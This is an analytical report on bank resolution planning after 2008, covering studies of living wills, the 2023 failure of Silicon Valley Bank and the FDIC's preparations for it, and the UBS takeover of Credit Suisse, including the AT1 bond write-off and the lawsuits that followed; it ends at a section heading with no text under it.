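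When banks submitted the first living wills in July 2012, JPMorgan had 3,391 subsidiaries, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America each had more than 2,000. Treasury & Risk's *U.S. banks spawn 10,000 units* (2012) cites these counts from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study and reported that banks had used the extra subsidiaries to lower their taxes and escape tighter regulation.

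*Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020) compared the fifty largest US bank holding companies just before the crisis with the fifty largest a decade later.

| Fifty largest US groups | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $178 billion | $252 billion |
| Legal entities, average | 232 | 189 |
| Legal entities, median | 59.5 | 39 |
| Legal entities, highest | 2,834 | 1,258 |
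| Industries, average | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| Countries, average | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The average number of entities fell by 18% while average assets grew by 41%. The banks remained in almost as many countries and nearly as many industries, so they mostly simplified their legal structures without giving up much business. Exact numbers depend on how one counts, but an earlier post by the same two economists on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), also shows a clear fall, from a median of 84 entities in 2007 to 42.5 in 2017.

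The worldwide evidence is less encouraging. The Financial Stability Board found that the average global systemically important bank had 1,203 subsidiaries in 44 jurisdictions, and that only 5% of those subsidiaries were banks. The numbers rose until 2011 and seem to have fallen between then and 2014. The trend after 2014 is unclear, partly because the commercial database used for the figures began covering many more US subsidiaries in 2017.

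The count may have fallen partly because banks sold businesses after the crisis to raise money, and not only because of living wills. To help separate the effect of the plans from other causes, Correa and Goldberg (2020), in *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk*, used the timetable for the first filings. Groups with more than $250 billion in assets had to file in July 2012, those above $100 billion a year later, and those between $50 billion and $100 billion in December 2013. If planning reduces complexity, the groups' complexity should fall in that order.

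Using US data from 1996 to 2018, Correa and Goldberg found that regulation aimed at organisational complexity significantly reduced it. The banks then posed less risk to the financial system but had more liquidity risk of their own, probably because a complex group has more sources of cash. The regulation's staggered dates help to rule out causes that affected all banks at once, but are less useful for ruling out the effects of other rules that also fell hardest on the largest banks.

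### Did investors stop expecting a rescue?

Investors accept a lower return from a bank they expect the government to rescue. If living wills make a rescue less likely, the bank's cost of capital should rise. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) tested this on 159 listed US banks between 2009 and 2016, 23 of which had to file living wills.

They calculated each bank's cost of capital as a weighted average:

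cost of capital = (E/V × cost of equity) + (B/V × cost of other debt) + (D/V × cost of deposits)

Here E is equity, D is deposits, B is all other debt, and V is the sum of the three. The costs of deposits and other debt were calculated from interest payments. The cost of equity is harder to observe, so it was estimated as the rate of return implied by a bank's share price and analysts' forecasts of its profits.

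They then built a "synthetic control" for each of the 23 banks, a weighted mix of banks without living wills whose cost of capital had followed a similar path before the requirement began. The estimated effect is the gap in cost of capital that later opened between the banks and their controls. To check whether chance could explain it, they repeated the procedure on banks without living wills and looked at how often a gap as large appeared.

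The cost of capital rose by an average of 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), or about a tenth of total funding costs. It rose more at banks that had posed more systemic risk in 2011. Most of the increase came from equity, whose cost rose by about 80 basis points. Deposit costs did not change measurably, as one would expect if deposit insurance already protects most depositors.

The estimates, multiplied by the banks' assets, total about $42 billion a year. Cetorelli and Traina interpret this as a reduction in the subsidy from expected bailouts. Citigroup accounts for a third of the total, with an increase of 76 basis points, while Wells Fargo's increase was 9. The banks also reduced their leverage.

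The study gives good evidence that something raised the largest banks' cost of capital after 2012, but weaker evidence that living wills were the cause. Stress tests and tighter capital and liquidity rules applied to many of the same banks in the same years. The study acknowledges this problem in the raw data and relies on synthetic controls to solve it, but there were hardly any banks of comparable size without living wills. The 23 banks had an average market value of about $41 billion before the requirement, against $9 billion for their synthetic controls. The deposit result doesn't show that living wills were the cause either, because a stress test would also leave the cost of insured deposits much the same. The claim that $42 billion is a lower bound holds only if the stress tests and other rules did not contribute to it.

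### The Financial Stability Board's evaluation

The Financial Stability Board's evaluation covered more countries, but it assessed resolution planning together with resolution regimes, capital surcharges, loss-absorbing debt and closer supervision. Its main method, difference-in-differences, compared how systemically important banks and other banks changed after 2012. If the systemically important banks changed more, the reforms may be responsible.

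Systemically important banks raised their risk-weighted capital ratios from around 12% in 2011 to around 16% in 2018. This was a larger increase than at ordinary banks, but the differences were often not statistically significant. Lending as a share of assets changed similarly in both groups. It is unclear from the evaluation whether the reforms had little effect on how banks behaved or whether the data were too noisy to show one.

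Market prices gave clearer evidence, though mostly about bail-in. The evaluation compared the cost of insuring a parent company's debt with the cost for its operating subsidiaries, which cancels out anything that affects the whole group. From 2014 the parent's debt became relatively more expensive to insure, as it should if investors expect the parent's creditors to take the losses. This method separates the effect of resolution from that of ordinary capital rules better than a comparison between banks can, but it cannot separate the effect of a bank's plan from that of the law that makes bail-in possible.

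The overall funding advantage of systemically important banks fell from its crisis peak after 2012 but remained at least as large as before the crisis. All four of the evaluation's studies found that it grew again when the pandemic struck in 2020, significantly in two of them. Investors apparently still thought a rescue was more likely in a general crisis than in calm markets.

### What happened when some banks no longer had to plan

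A 2019 rule change freed banks with less than $250 billion in assets from living wills, which made it possible to test the effect of removing the requirement. *Strong Wills, Strong Outcomes?* (Erten and Ongena, 2026) uses a regression-discontinuity design, which compares banks just below a threshold with banks just above it, assuming they are otherwise similar.

The banks exempted from writing living wills became more complex and more profitable. They also lent more and on easier terms, especially through loans that would be harder to deal with if the bank failed, such as loans without covenants (conditions that protect the lender). Their growth in complexity after the exemption is some of the better evidence that living wills had been limiting it.

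It is less clear whether the extra lending was beneficial. The February 2026 version of the paper reported no change in the banks' riskiness and concluded that crisis planning inefficiently suppressed credit. The later version says only that the requirements may reduce the supply of credit. The same round of deregulation also relaxed stress-testing and liquidity rules for many US banks with less than $250 billion in assets, so the effect of planning can't be cleanly separated from the effects of those changes. The results also come from banks near the threshold and may not apply to JPMorgan or Citigroup, which are many times larger.

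### Still too big to fail?

Sceptics point first to the banks' size. A speaker at a US Senate hearing during the 2013–14 Congress noted that the four largest US banks were 25% larger than in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2018) records that most large firms had kept growing in dollar terms since the Dodd-Frank Act, which led some critics to propose breaking them up.

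Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that too-big-to-fail "is still with us", disagreeing with the draft of the Financial Stability Board's evaluation. He thought the draft took too narrow a view of equity. A bank with plenty of equity needs to cut back less after a loss, so it does less damage to everyone else whether or not it fails. If he is right, a large increase in equity might achieve more than further planning.

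The Financial Stability Board concedes much of this. Its final report says that the largest banks are still large and complex, and that a shock to one of them could affect a whole economy. But it argues that authorities have more options than in 2008, because nearly all the countries where these banks have their headquarters now have a legal regime for resolving them, and the banks are better able to absorb losses. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, criticised the draft report from the opposite direction, calling its conclusions on complexity insufficiently supported (BPI 2020).

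The banks' growth is a fair objection to the claim that the problem is solved, but a weaker objection to planning, because section 165(d) does not require a bank to shrink unless its plan fails review and the bank does not fix it. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) defends living wills on similarly limited grounds, as a pragmatic part of the post-crisis reforms.

### The cost of planning

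There are few estimates of what banks spend on planning. Zhang writes of "countless hours" of work by banks, lawyers and regulators but gives no total. The Financial Stability Board judged that the reforms as a whole brought society a net benefit, but it measured costs only through the price of bank credit, so it gives no separate figure for the staff, consultants and computer systems that planning requires.

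The $42 billion a year from Cetorelli and Traina is a different kind of cost. If it is a lost subsidy, the banks' investors are worse off but taxpayers carry less risk. Any reduction in sound lending, such as Erten and Ongena's results suggest, would harm the wider economy.

US officials now want resolution planning to involve less paperwork. Travis Hill of the FDIC wants to replace banks' lengthy narratives with rapid access to critical operational data during a failure, according to *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026). Shorter plans would cost less to draft, but Hill's approach depends on banks producing reliable data quickly, which Citigroup has worked hard for years to do.

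## Silicon Valley Bank: a failure that outran its plan

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, two days after announcing a loss on a sale of bonds. It had filed its first resolution plan only 99 days before it failed, and the FDIC was still reviewing the plan. Over the following weekend, US authorities decided to protect all the bank's deposits, including uninsured ones.

### From Wednesday to Monday

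SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that finance them. Its assets nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). At the end of 2022, it had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits. US deposit insurance normally stops at $250,000, and about 88% of SVB's deposits were uninsured when it failed. The bank had also invested heavily in bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, unrealised losses on one part of its bond portfolio equalled 89% of its highest-quality capital.

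On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise about $2.25 billion in new capital. On Thursday its share price fell by 60% and customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The FSB attributes the speed of the withdrawals partly to social media and partly to the customers, a close network of investors and technology firms. Most of them had accounts at other banks that could receive the money immediately, and SVB set no daily limit on withdrawals.

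That evening the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that SVB might fail. Federal Reserve staff tried to help the bank arrange collateral for a loan from the discount window. By Friday morning, SVB expected customers to request another $100 billion that day, and it lacked the collateral to borrow what it needed. Thursday's withdrawals and Friday's expected requests together came to about four-fifths of its year-end deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB at 11:15 a.m. and appointed the FDIC as receiver to wind up the bank.

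The FDIC began with an ordinary resolution. It moved the insured deposits to a new temporary bank and promised uninsured depositors a partial payment within a week. It listed 24 potential bidders on Friday but did not start marketing the bank until Saturday evening, with bids due on Sunday afternoon. Only one valid bid arrived, according to GAO's first review of the failures, from April 2023. That bid failed the least-cost test, which requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least. Two other bidders had not obtained approval from their boards.

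By then depositors were also withdrawing money from other banks. On Sunday 12 March, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets. That evening the authorities announced that they would protect every deposit at Signature and Silicon Valley Bank, and on Monday both banks opened for normal business under FDIC control.

### Which plans existed

SVB's parent company was apparently not required to file a living will, because it was below the $250 billion threshold that regulators set in 2019. The bank itself came under a separate FDIC rule, which requires plans to help the agency resolve insured banks. The FDIC introduced the rule in 2012 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In November 2018 it suspended filings while it considered changing the rule, and in January 2021 it resumed them only for banks with at least $100 billion. SVB passed that size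 during 2021 and filed its plan on 1 December 2022.

The FDIC's moratorium had delayed SVB's plan, and the bank had not missed a deadline. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), SVB would probably have filed in 2019, and Signature in 2021, if the FDIC had not suspended the requirement. Signature's first plan was instead due in June 2023, three months after the bank failed.

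The FDIC takes between four and six months to review a plan, so SVB had received no feedback. FDIC staff told GAO that, in their preliminary view, the plan was not thorough. It listed no potential buyers for all or part of the bank, and it did not detail how much cash the bank would need, where the cash would come from, or how the bank would communicate in a crisis. This was some of the information the FDIC most needed that weekend. The bank's own plan was hardly ready to use, though Zhang and Gould both count SVB among the cases in which authorities set prepared arrangements aside.

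The FDIC also had a framework for resolving large regional banks, drafted in August 2022. Its representative timeline ran about 18 months, from when a bank was put on a watch list to when it failed. The FDIC Office of Inspector General compared this timeline with the three large bank failures of 2023, including First Republic Bank's in May.

| Phase before failure | FDIC's timeline | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
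|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | 270 days | 323 days | 345 days | None |
| Heightened monitoring | 180 days | None | None | 48 days |
| Final preparations | 90 days | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |

The FDIC had been watching SVB for almost eleven months, but it had one day to do work that the timeline spread over three months. The framework said that the length of each phase would vary, and in November 2022 a senior FDIC official told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail quickly, by running out of cash. Yet the procedures depended on the slower timetable. For example, two FDIC divisions were supposed to discuss their roles in a particular resolution during the heightened monitoring phase, which never took place for SVB or Signature.

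### The guarantee, the bridge banks and the lending facility

The least-cost test generally prevents the FDIC from protecting uninsured depositors if that would increase the insurance fund's losses. In 1991, Congress created the systemic risk exception for cases in which following the test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend using the exception in writing, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President.

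On Sunday 12 March the Federal Reserve Board met at 1:30 p.m. and the FDIC's board at 5 p.m., and both voted unanimously for the exception. The Treasury Secretary approved it at 5:56 p.m., and the authorities announced it at 6:15 p.m.

Officials acted mainly because they feared that if SVB's uninsured depositors lost money, uninsured depositors at other banks would withdraw theirs, and several banks were already struggling to meet withdrawals. They also worried about businesses that kept their working cash at SVB. Some could not pay their staff that Friday, and some sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar to raise the money.

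The FDIC kept the two banks running through bridge banks, which are temporary banks that carry on a failed bank's business until the authorities find a permanent solution. It moved all of SVB's deposits, about $119 billion, and almost all of its assets into a bridge bank, and replaced the directors and most of the senior executives. On 26 March it agreed to sell the deposits and loans to First Citizens, another US bank. The rescue covered depositors, but SVB's shareholders lost their investment and its unsecured creditors took losses.

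The Federal Reserve also set up the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered other banks loans of up to a year. Banks could borrow against the face value of government bonds and similar securities, even if the market price had fallen. For instance, a bank with a $100 bond now worth $85 could borrow $100 against it instead of selling it at a loss, as SVB had done. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover any losses on the programme. On 5 April 2023, banks had $79 billion of these loans outstanding.

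### What it cost, and whether a better plan would have helped

Axios' *How do we fend off another banking crisis?* (August 2023) put the FDIC's losses at about $20 billion for SVB and $13 billion for First Republic. When the FDIC uses the systemic risk exception, the law requires it to recover any resulting loss through special charges on the banking industry. Large depositors may also take less care in choosing a bank if they expect the government to protect them again.

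GAO found that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the following week. However, nobody can know what would have happened without the guarantee, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the new lending programme, which began at the same time.

A better plan from SVB might have produced more bids, because the FDIC could have approached likely buyers with information already prepared. Whether it would have avoided the guarantee is less clear. The FSB concluded that the authorities used the exception more because other banks had similar businesses or funding than because of the failed banks' size, and a plan for SVB alone could have done little about those similarities.

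First Republic had filed its third plan by the time it failed on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day without using the exception. The better plan may have mattered less than the extra time the authorities had to prepare. Depositors had begun to leave seven weeks earlier, and emergency support for the banking system was already in place when the bank failed.

The failure of SVB's British subsidiary tells us more about planning. The Bank of England had intended to put the subsidiary through an insolvency procedure if it failed, because it provided no critical functions in the UK. On Friday 10 March the subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in five to six hours, and the Bank of England announced that insolvency would follow unless something changed. It kept preparing other options over the weekend, and on Monday it transferred the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The insolvency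 plan gave officials a fallback they were confident they could carry out if they found nothing better.

### What nobody had rehearsed

In its April review of its own supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. The review stopped at 8 March (preface), so it gives little evidence on how the authorities handled the failure.

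Before the run, examiners had already found weaknesses in SVB's arrangements for a cash shortage. In 2020 they found that the bank's stress tests gave no insight into periods of 30 days or less, and a year later that its emergency funding plan was out of date. Yet the bank kept the highest liquidity rating until June 2022. It did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window that year, and when it needed to borrow in March 2023, it lacked the right collateral and operational arrangements.

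The FDIC's preparations were also incomplete. The division that handles failed banks did not receive SVB's plan until 9 March, although another division had had it since December. Its staff were generally unfamiliar with the new framework and used procedures written for smaller banks. The framework's detailed guides still listed 35 high-priority gaps. In the branch responsible for resolution planning, 28 of the 97 posts were vacant.

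FDIC staff had held one exercise on Signature, in November 2022, in which they discussed three questions but did not simulate a failure. They concluded that the likely strategy was liquidation. In December staff proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank, but the FDIC had not held it by March 2023. That month the FDIC was running Signature as a bridge bank with every deposit protected.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that confusion over roles led to duplicated work and inconsistent messages. Separate FDIC divisions also made multiple requests for data, which confused the failed banks' staff. Missing information made it harder for officials to work out how SVB was organised and how it depended on its parent company.

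Some of the FDIC's preparation was useful even though the failures did not follow the expected timetable. The agency had template documents for setting up a bridge bank and an established process for finding executives, so it could quickly open both bridge banks and appoint their chief executives. It also promptly offered retention packages to thousands of employees. This experience suggests that preparing for tasks common to many failures is more valuable than predicting one failure in detail.

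### The FDIC's rule since the failures

The FDIC adopted a stricter rule on 20 June 2024, by three votes to two. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Adopts New Final Rule for IDI Resolution Plans* (2024) notes that the agency presented it partly as a response to the 2023 failures. The rule required full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and more limited information from those with between $50 billion and $100 billion. It also introduced periodic tests, in which a bank might have to show that it could keep critical services running or quickly fill a virtual data room, the secure website where potential buyers examine a failed bank's records.

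The FDIC began to relax these requirements less than a year later. In April 2025 it exempted banks from some of the required content. Law360's *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ* linked the exemptions both to the lessons of 2023 and to the second Trump administration's wider effort to reduce regulation. On 31 December the FDIC (2025) said it was developing amendments to the rule itself.

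The FDIC's board voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to propose those amendments, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reported. The proposal would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion and adjust it over time. Banks would no longer have to build their plans around failure scenarios. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the changes would remove more than half of the required content and focus the plans on operational information the FDIC could use in a failure.

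SVB's failure gives some support to this approach, since the FDIC lacked basic information about the bank and its own timeline proved wrong. But SVB's plan also lacked a list of potential buyers and an account of the bank's cash needs, so cutting too much of the analysis could leave the FDIC with the same gaps.

The consultation closed on 31 August 2026, and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule since. KPMG (2026) reports that banks' first filings would be due no earlier than 270 days after a final rule takes effect. In the meantime, the FDIC has excused all banks covered by the current rule from filing in October 2026 and October 2027. SVB's first plan arrived so late because the FDIC had previously suspended filings in 2018. The new pause matters more for any bank that has grown past the threshold since December 2022 than for the banks that filed then and are still operating,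 because the FDIC has at least an old plan for the latter.

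## Credit Suisse: an approved plan that the authorities did not use

In March 2023 Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, came closer to resolution than any other global systemically important bank had. Swiss officials had drafted an order to recapitalise it at its creditors' expense, and the main foreign authorities were ready to support them. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the Swiss officials announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take it over. Critics cite the case as proof that authorities abandon their plans in a crisis. Defenders of planning reply that the officials had a choice that weekend only because they had prepared an alternative.

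### Three Swiss plans

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervises the country's banks and is their resolution authority. After the takeover, the Swiss finance ministry asked the Expert Group on Banking Stability to review the rules for banks that are too big to fail. The group's report, *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), distinguishes three main documents.

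| Plan | Author | What it covers | FINMA's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | The bank | Restoring the bank's strength without state intervention | Approves it, without confirming that it is ready to use |
| Emergency plan | The bank | Continuing the functions that matter most to the Swiss economy, mainly deposits, lending and payments | Judges whether the measures are likely to work |
| Resolution plan | FINMA | Restructuring or liquidating the whole group, including its foreign companies | Writes it and would carry it out |

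If recovery fails, FINMA steps in at the parent company and converts its bonds into shares, under the single point of entry strategy. For a global bank, the emergency plan is the last resort, and would keep the Swiss functions running while the rest of the group went bankrupt.

### The ratings of April 2023

About a month after the takeover, FINMA (2023) published its yearly assessment of these plans. It described the situation at the end of 2022 and left out later events. FINMA still considered Credit Suisse's emergency plan ready to implement.

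FINMA assessed nine categories of preparation for resolving each bank's whole group. According to its *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, both Credit Suisse and UBS met the requirements for legal structure and essentially met those for operational continuity. They had largely finished preparing to value the bank and restructure it after a bail-in. Each had again tested whether it could supply the data for a bail-in within 12 hours. An outside assessment had confirmed that a bail-in was legally and practically feasible in the US capital market. The main unfinished task was to implement new liquidity rules, which the banks had to do by January 2024.

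FINMA uses green for plans that "essentially meet the statutory requirements and appear to be a viable option". It added that whether to use a plan or do something else would depend on the crisis. So even the best rating was a judgement about preparation, and investors could not take it as a promise that FINMA would use the plan.

Under the rating system, until the end of 2022, FINMA also let the two large banks hold less loss-absorbing debt as a reward for becoming easier to resolve, and both had earned the maximum reduction. The reduction did no obvious harm at Credit Suisse, which held far more than its minimum. Since January 2023 FINMA has been able to impose extra capital or liquidity requirements on a bank with unresolved obstacles. But as the Expert Group on Banking Stability pointed out, FINMA still could not order a bank to reorganise itself to make resolution easier, although the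 international standard calls for that power.

### Drafting the bail-in

Credit Suisse had been through years of scandals, weak profits and changes of management. In the summer of 2022 FINMA began intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group, a standing committee of the Swiss authorities and the most important foreign ones. In October, rumours about the bank's solvency spread on social media and customers withdrew up to CHF 15 billion (slightly more than US$15 billion) a day. The bank paid them from its own reserves.

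In November, four months before Credit Suisse failed, two more US regulators were invited to join the group: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and New York State's financial regulator. The SEC mattered because American investors held many of the bonds that FINMA would convert. It took some time to join because its commissioners first had to accept the terms of the group's cooperation agreements.

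In November 2022 and again in March 2023, FINMA valued Credit Suisse for a bail-in. It planned to convert all the available debt. A partial conversion might have been enough to reopen the bank on the first day, but if the bank had then kept losing business and used up the new capital, bankruptcy would have been the only option left. As far as the authorities knew, no ordinary savers held the bail-in bonds.

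According to the FSB, the valuations suggested that Credit Suisse would have reopened with core capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). The expert group's figures show where this number comes from. At the end of 2022 the bank had CHF 36.7 billion of core capital and CHF 251 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14.6%. The bail-in would have written off about CHF 16 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital and are meant to absorb losses before its other debt does. It would also have converted about CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds into shares. Without further losses, that gives:

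(36.7 + 16 + 57) / 251 ≈ 44%

The regulatory minimum was 10%, so the resolved bank could have absorbed very large losses and restructuring costs.

FINMA then had to turn the strategy into a legal order that foreign authorities would recognise. It went through the order's content with them, using English translations of German drafts, partly because English law governed some of the bonds. It had needed seven to ten days to launch a resolution, and it cut this to five. The crisis management group received near-final documents on the morning of Saturday 18 March. FINMA had also told the group that a merger was possible.

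### The weekend of 18 and 19 March

The final run began in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and on Wednesday 15 March one of its largest shareholders publicly ruled out investing more. Customers again withdrew money. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, for up to CHF 50 billion. That evening the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital was still above the minimum.

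The authorities considered a merger, the prepared resolution and nationalisation, but rejected nationalisation early on. Each option would have required large loans from the central bank, some of them guaranteed by the government. Swiss law did not yet provide for such a guarantee, so even the prepared resolution depended on emergency legislation. The government could pass this legislation quickly because officials had already drafted a permanent law on such guarantees.

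| | Prepared resolution | UBS takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of AT1 bonds (CHF 16 billion) | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds (CHF 57 billion) | Receive shares in Credit Suisse | Keep their bonds |
| Central bank credit | CHF 100 billion with a government guarantee, on top of ordinary emergency loans | Up to CHF 250 billion, of which the government guaranteed CHF 100 billion |
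| Credit Suisse afterwards | Independent, with new managers | Part of UBS |

The government also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. An emergency decree allowed the merger to go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The takeover closed on 12 June. By August Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans and UBS had given up the loss guarantee. The federal government lost nothing and earned about CHF 200 million in fees.

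Despite that outcome, the guarantees exposed the government to risk. The expert group considered a loss on the CHF 9 billion guarantee a real possibility when the government gave it. The takeover also departed from the usual order of losses, since shareholders received something while the AT1 holders received nothing. The terms of the AT1 bonds required a full write-off once the government had given extraordinary support, and FINMA ordered one.

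### Why the officials preferred a takeover

The most persuasive reason for not using the plan is that it might not have restored confidence. A bail-in supplies capital, but Credit Suisse already had enough capital by the official measures. Too few customers trusted its managers and its business. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, argued in April 2023 that the surviving bank would still have been Credit Suisse and that resolution would have damaged its reputation further. A capital ratio well above the minimum had not stopped the run, so a much higher one might not have stopped it either. The resolved bank would also have had new managers and ample cash, but officials would have had to convince customers of its future by Monday morning.

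Officials also feared market turmoil. Converting CHF 57 billion of bonds would have imposed losses on pension funds, insurers and other institutions. Investors might then have sold similar bonds issued by other banks, making it harder for those banks to borrow. Thomas Jordan, then head of the central bank, said starting a resolution at such a time could have triggered a global financial crisis.

Most of the expert group's interviewees, including foreign officials and private institutions, thought this risk was considerably smaller. The 13 large investors interviewed for the FSB's review had mostly expected a resolution, and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. These interviews took place after the markets had calmed, which makes it easier to play down the danger. But the takeover also unsettled the market for AT1 bonds. The write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds led authorities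 in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union to publish statements reassuring investors in such bonds.

The legal risk came mainly from US law, which treats the exchange of a bond for a share as a sale of securities that the issuer must either register with the SEC or fit within an exemption. Registration takes too long to complete over a weekend. The SEC does not confirm in advance that an exemption applies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. FINMA had worked with the SEC and was reasonably confident about the exemption. SEC staff, however, told the FSB that a bank would struggle to compile the required disclosures and up-to-date accounts over a weekend unless it had prepared them beforehand. In its ratings, FINMA reported only the favourable outside assessment.

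Finally, the authorities had a buyer in UBS, which could assure customers on Monday that a stronger bank stood behind their deposits. The merger also did not depend on a method that nobody had tried on a global bank. The drawback is that Switzerland now has only one global bank, which is very large compared with the national economy.

The expert group suggested another explanation, that the resolution plan was too rigid. FINMA had prepared an open-bank bail-in, in which the existing company stays in business and its creditors become its owners. It had not prepared the closed version that US authorities favour, which uses a bridge company. The closed version would have put less time pressure on converting the bonds, and might have given FINMA time to reduce the legal risks and look for buyers.

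FINMA also had not planned to sell the whole bank to a private buyer within a resolution, because it considered the bank too large and complex. In such a sale, Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost everything and the holders of bail-in bonds would have borne some of the losses before UBS took over. The Swiss authorities believed they would still have needed an emergency decree to override UBS's shareholders, but the sale would have drawn on the buyer's reputation while imposing losses in the normal order. Because nobody had prepared for it, officials had to choose between a bail-in and a sale.

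### Could the resolution have worked?

The FSB concluded that the authorities could have carried out the resolution. Its review found no remaining material obstacles, and the foreign authorities confirmed that they had been ready to support it. FINMA has said that it would have ordered the resolution that Sunday if the banks had not reached an agreement.

The FSB wrote the international standard under review and prepared its report in consultation with the authorities involved, so it is not a neutral judge. It also lists a good deal of unfinished work, including secure public funding, clear answers on foreign securities law, and plans for more than one method of resolution. "Executable" therefore means that officials could have issued the order and expected other countries to recognise it. It does not mean that customers would have stayed, which the FSB acknowledges was uncertain.

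The expert group was more cautious. Most of its interviewees believed the risks of a bail-in could be overcome, but the group thought a more pessimistic view could also be justified. It criticised the authorities for not explaining their decision in detail, and found that outsiders could not tell who had decided against the plan or how. It recommended that FINMA prepare several options, including a bridge bank, and that the authorities regularly test their readiness in crisis simulations.

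A third analysis, *Swiss Too-Big-To-Fail Approach and the Feasibility of Resolution* (2023), is by Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017. He argued that authorities may well hesitate to put any global bank into resolution, because such a bank is most likely to fail when the whole financial system is under stress. Even a modest chance of starting a full-blown crisis may then seem too great a risk. A plan may provide enough capital and cash on paper, but customers can still leave so quickly that the business collapses.

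This is compatible with the FSB's finding, because officials can have a plan they are able to carry out and still shrink from using it. If Tarullo is right, better drafting will only partly solve the problem. Tarullo therefore wanted Switzerland to put at least as much effort into keeping UBS healthy and planning its recovery as into planning its resolution. The memo's proposals included:

- a team of perhaps thirty FINMA supervisors who work only on UBS
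- clear legal authority to make a bank fix serious weaknesses in its management
- regular exercises in which officials, together with people who know the markets, play out a crisis at UBS
- a way to convert AT1 bonds into shares while the bank can still be saved, or higher equity requirements if that proves impractical

Tarullo did not recommend giving up resolution planning. Such planning raises the chance that officials will use the plan, and it exposes weaknesses that would also hinder a recovery. Recovery planning and resolution planning can conflict, though, for instance over how much cash a bank should keep in its subsidiaries.

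### The fight over the written-off bonds

The AT1 holders sued. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, reported that a court had cancelled FINMA's write-down, a decision that might leave UBS owing billions. The case was still pending in October 2026.

In the meantime, other courts have mostly sided with the Swiss state:

- In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a claim by AT1 holders against Switzerland. It held that the country had acted as a regulator and not as a private participant in the market, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).
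- The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers, as described by Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*.
- In October the same court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut bonuses for the top three levels of Credit Suisse's management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

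The bonus ruling overturned a lower court's decision that the government could suspend the payments but not cancel them. In its commentary *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), Bilanz welcomed the ruling as support for the government's handling of the crisis and asked what it would mean for the bonds. The ruling is at most a hint about the bond case, because that case also depends on the terms of the bonds.

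The litigation weakens one argument for the takeover. Officials had worried that investors would challenge a bail-in, but the takeover left the state defending itself in court for more than three years. A formal resolution might have been safer in one respect because, as the expert group notes, Swiss courts can compensate investors who successfully challenge a restructuring plan but cannot undo the resolution. FINMA ordered the AT1 write-down outside resolution, and a court cancelled it. Investors would probably have sued after a bail-in too, including in the United States, where the Swiss limit on remedies might not have protected the authorities.

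### Reform since 2023

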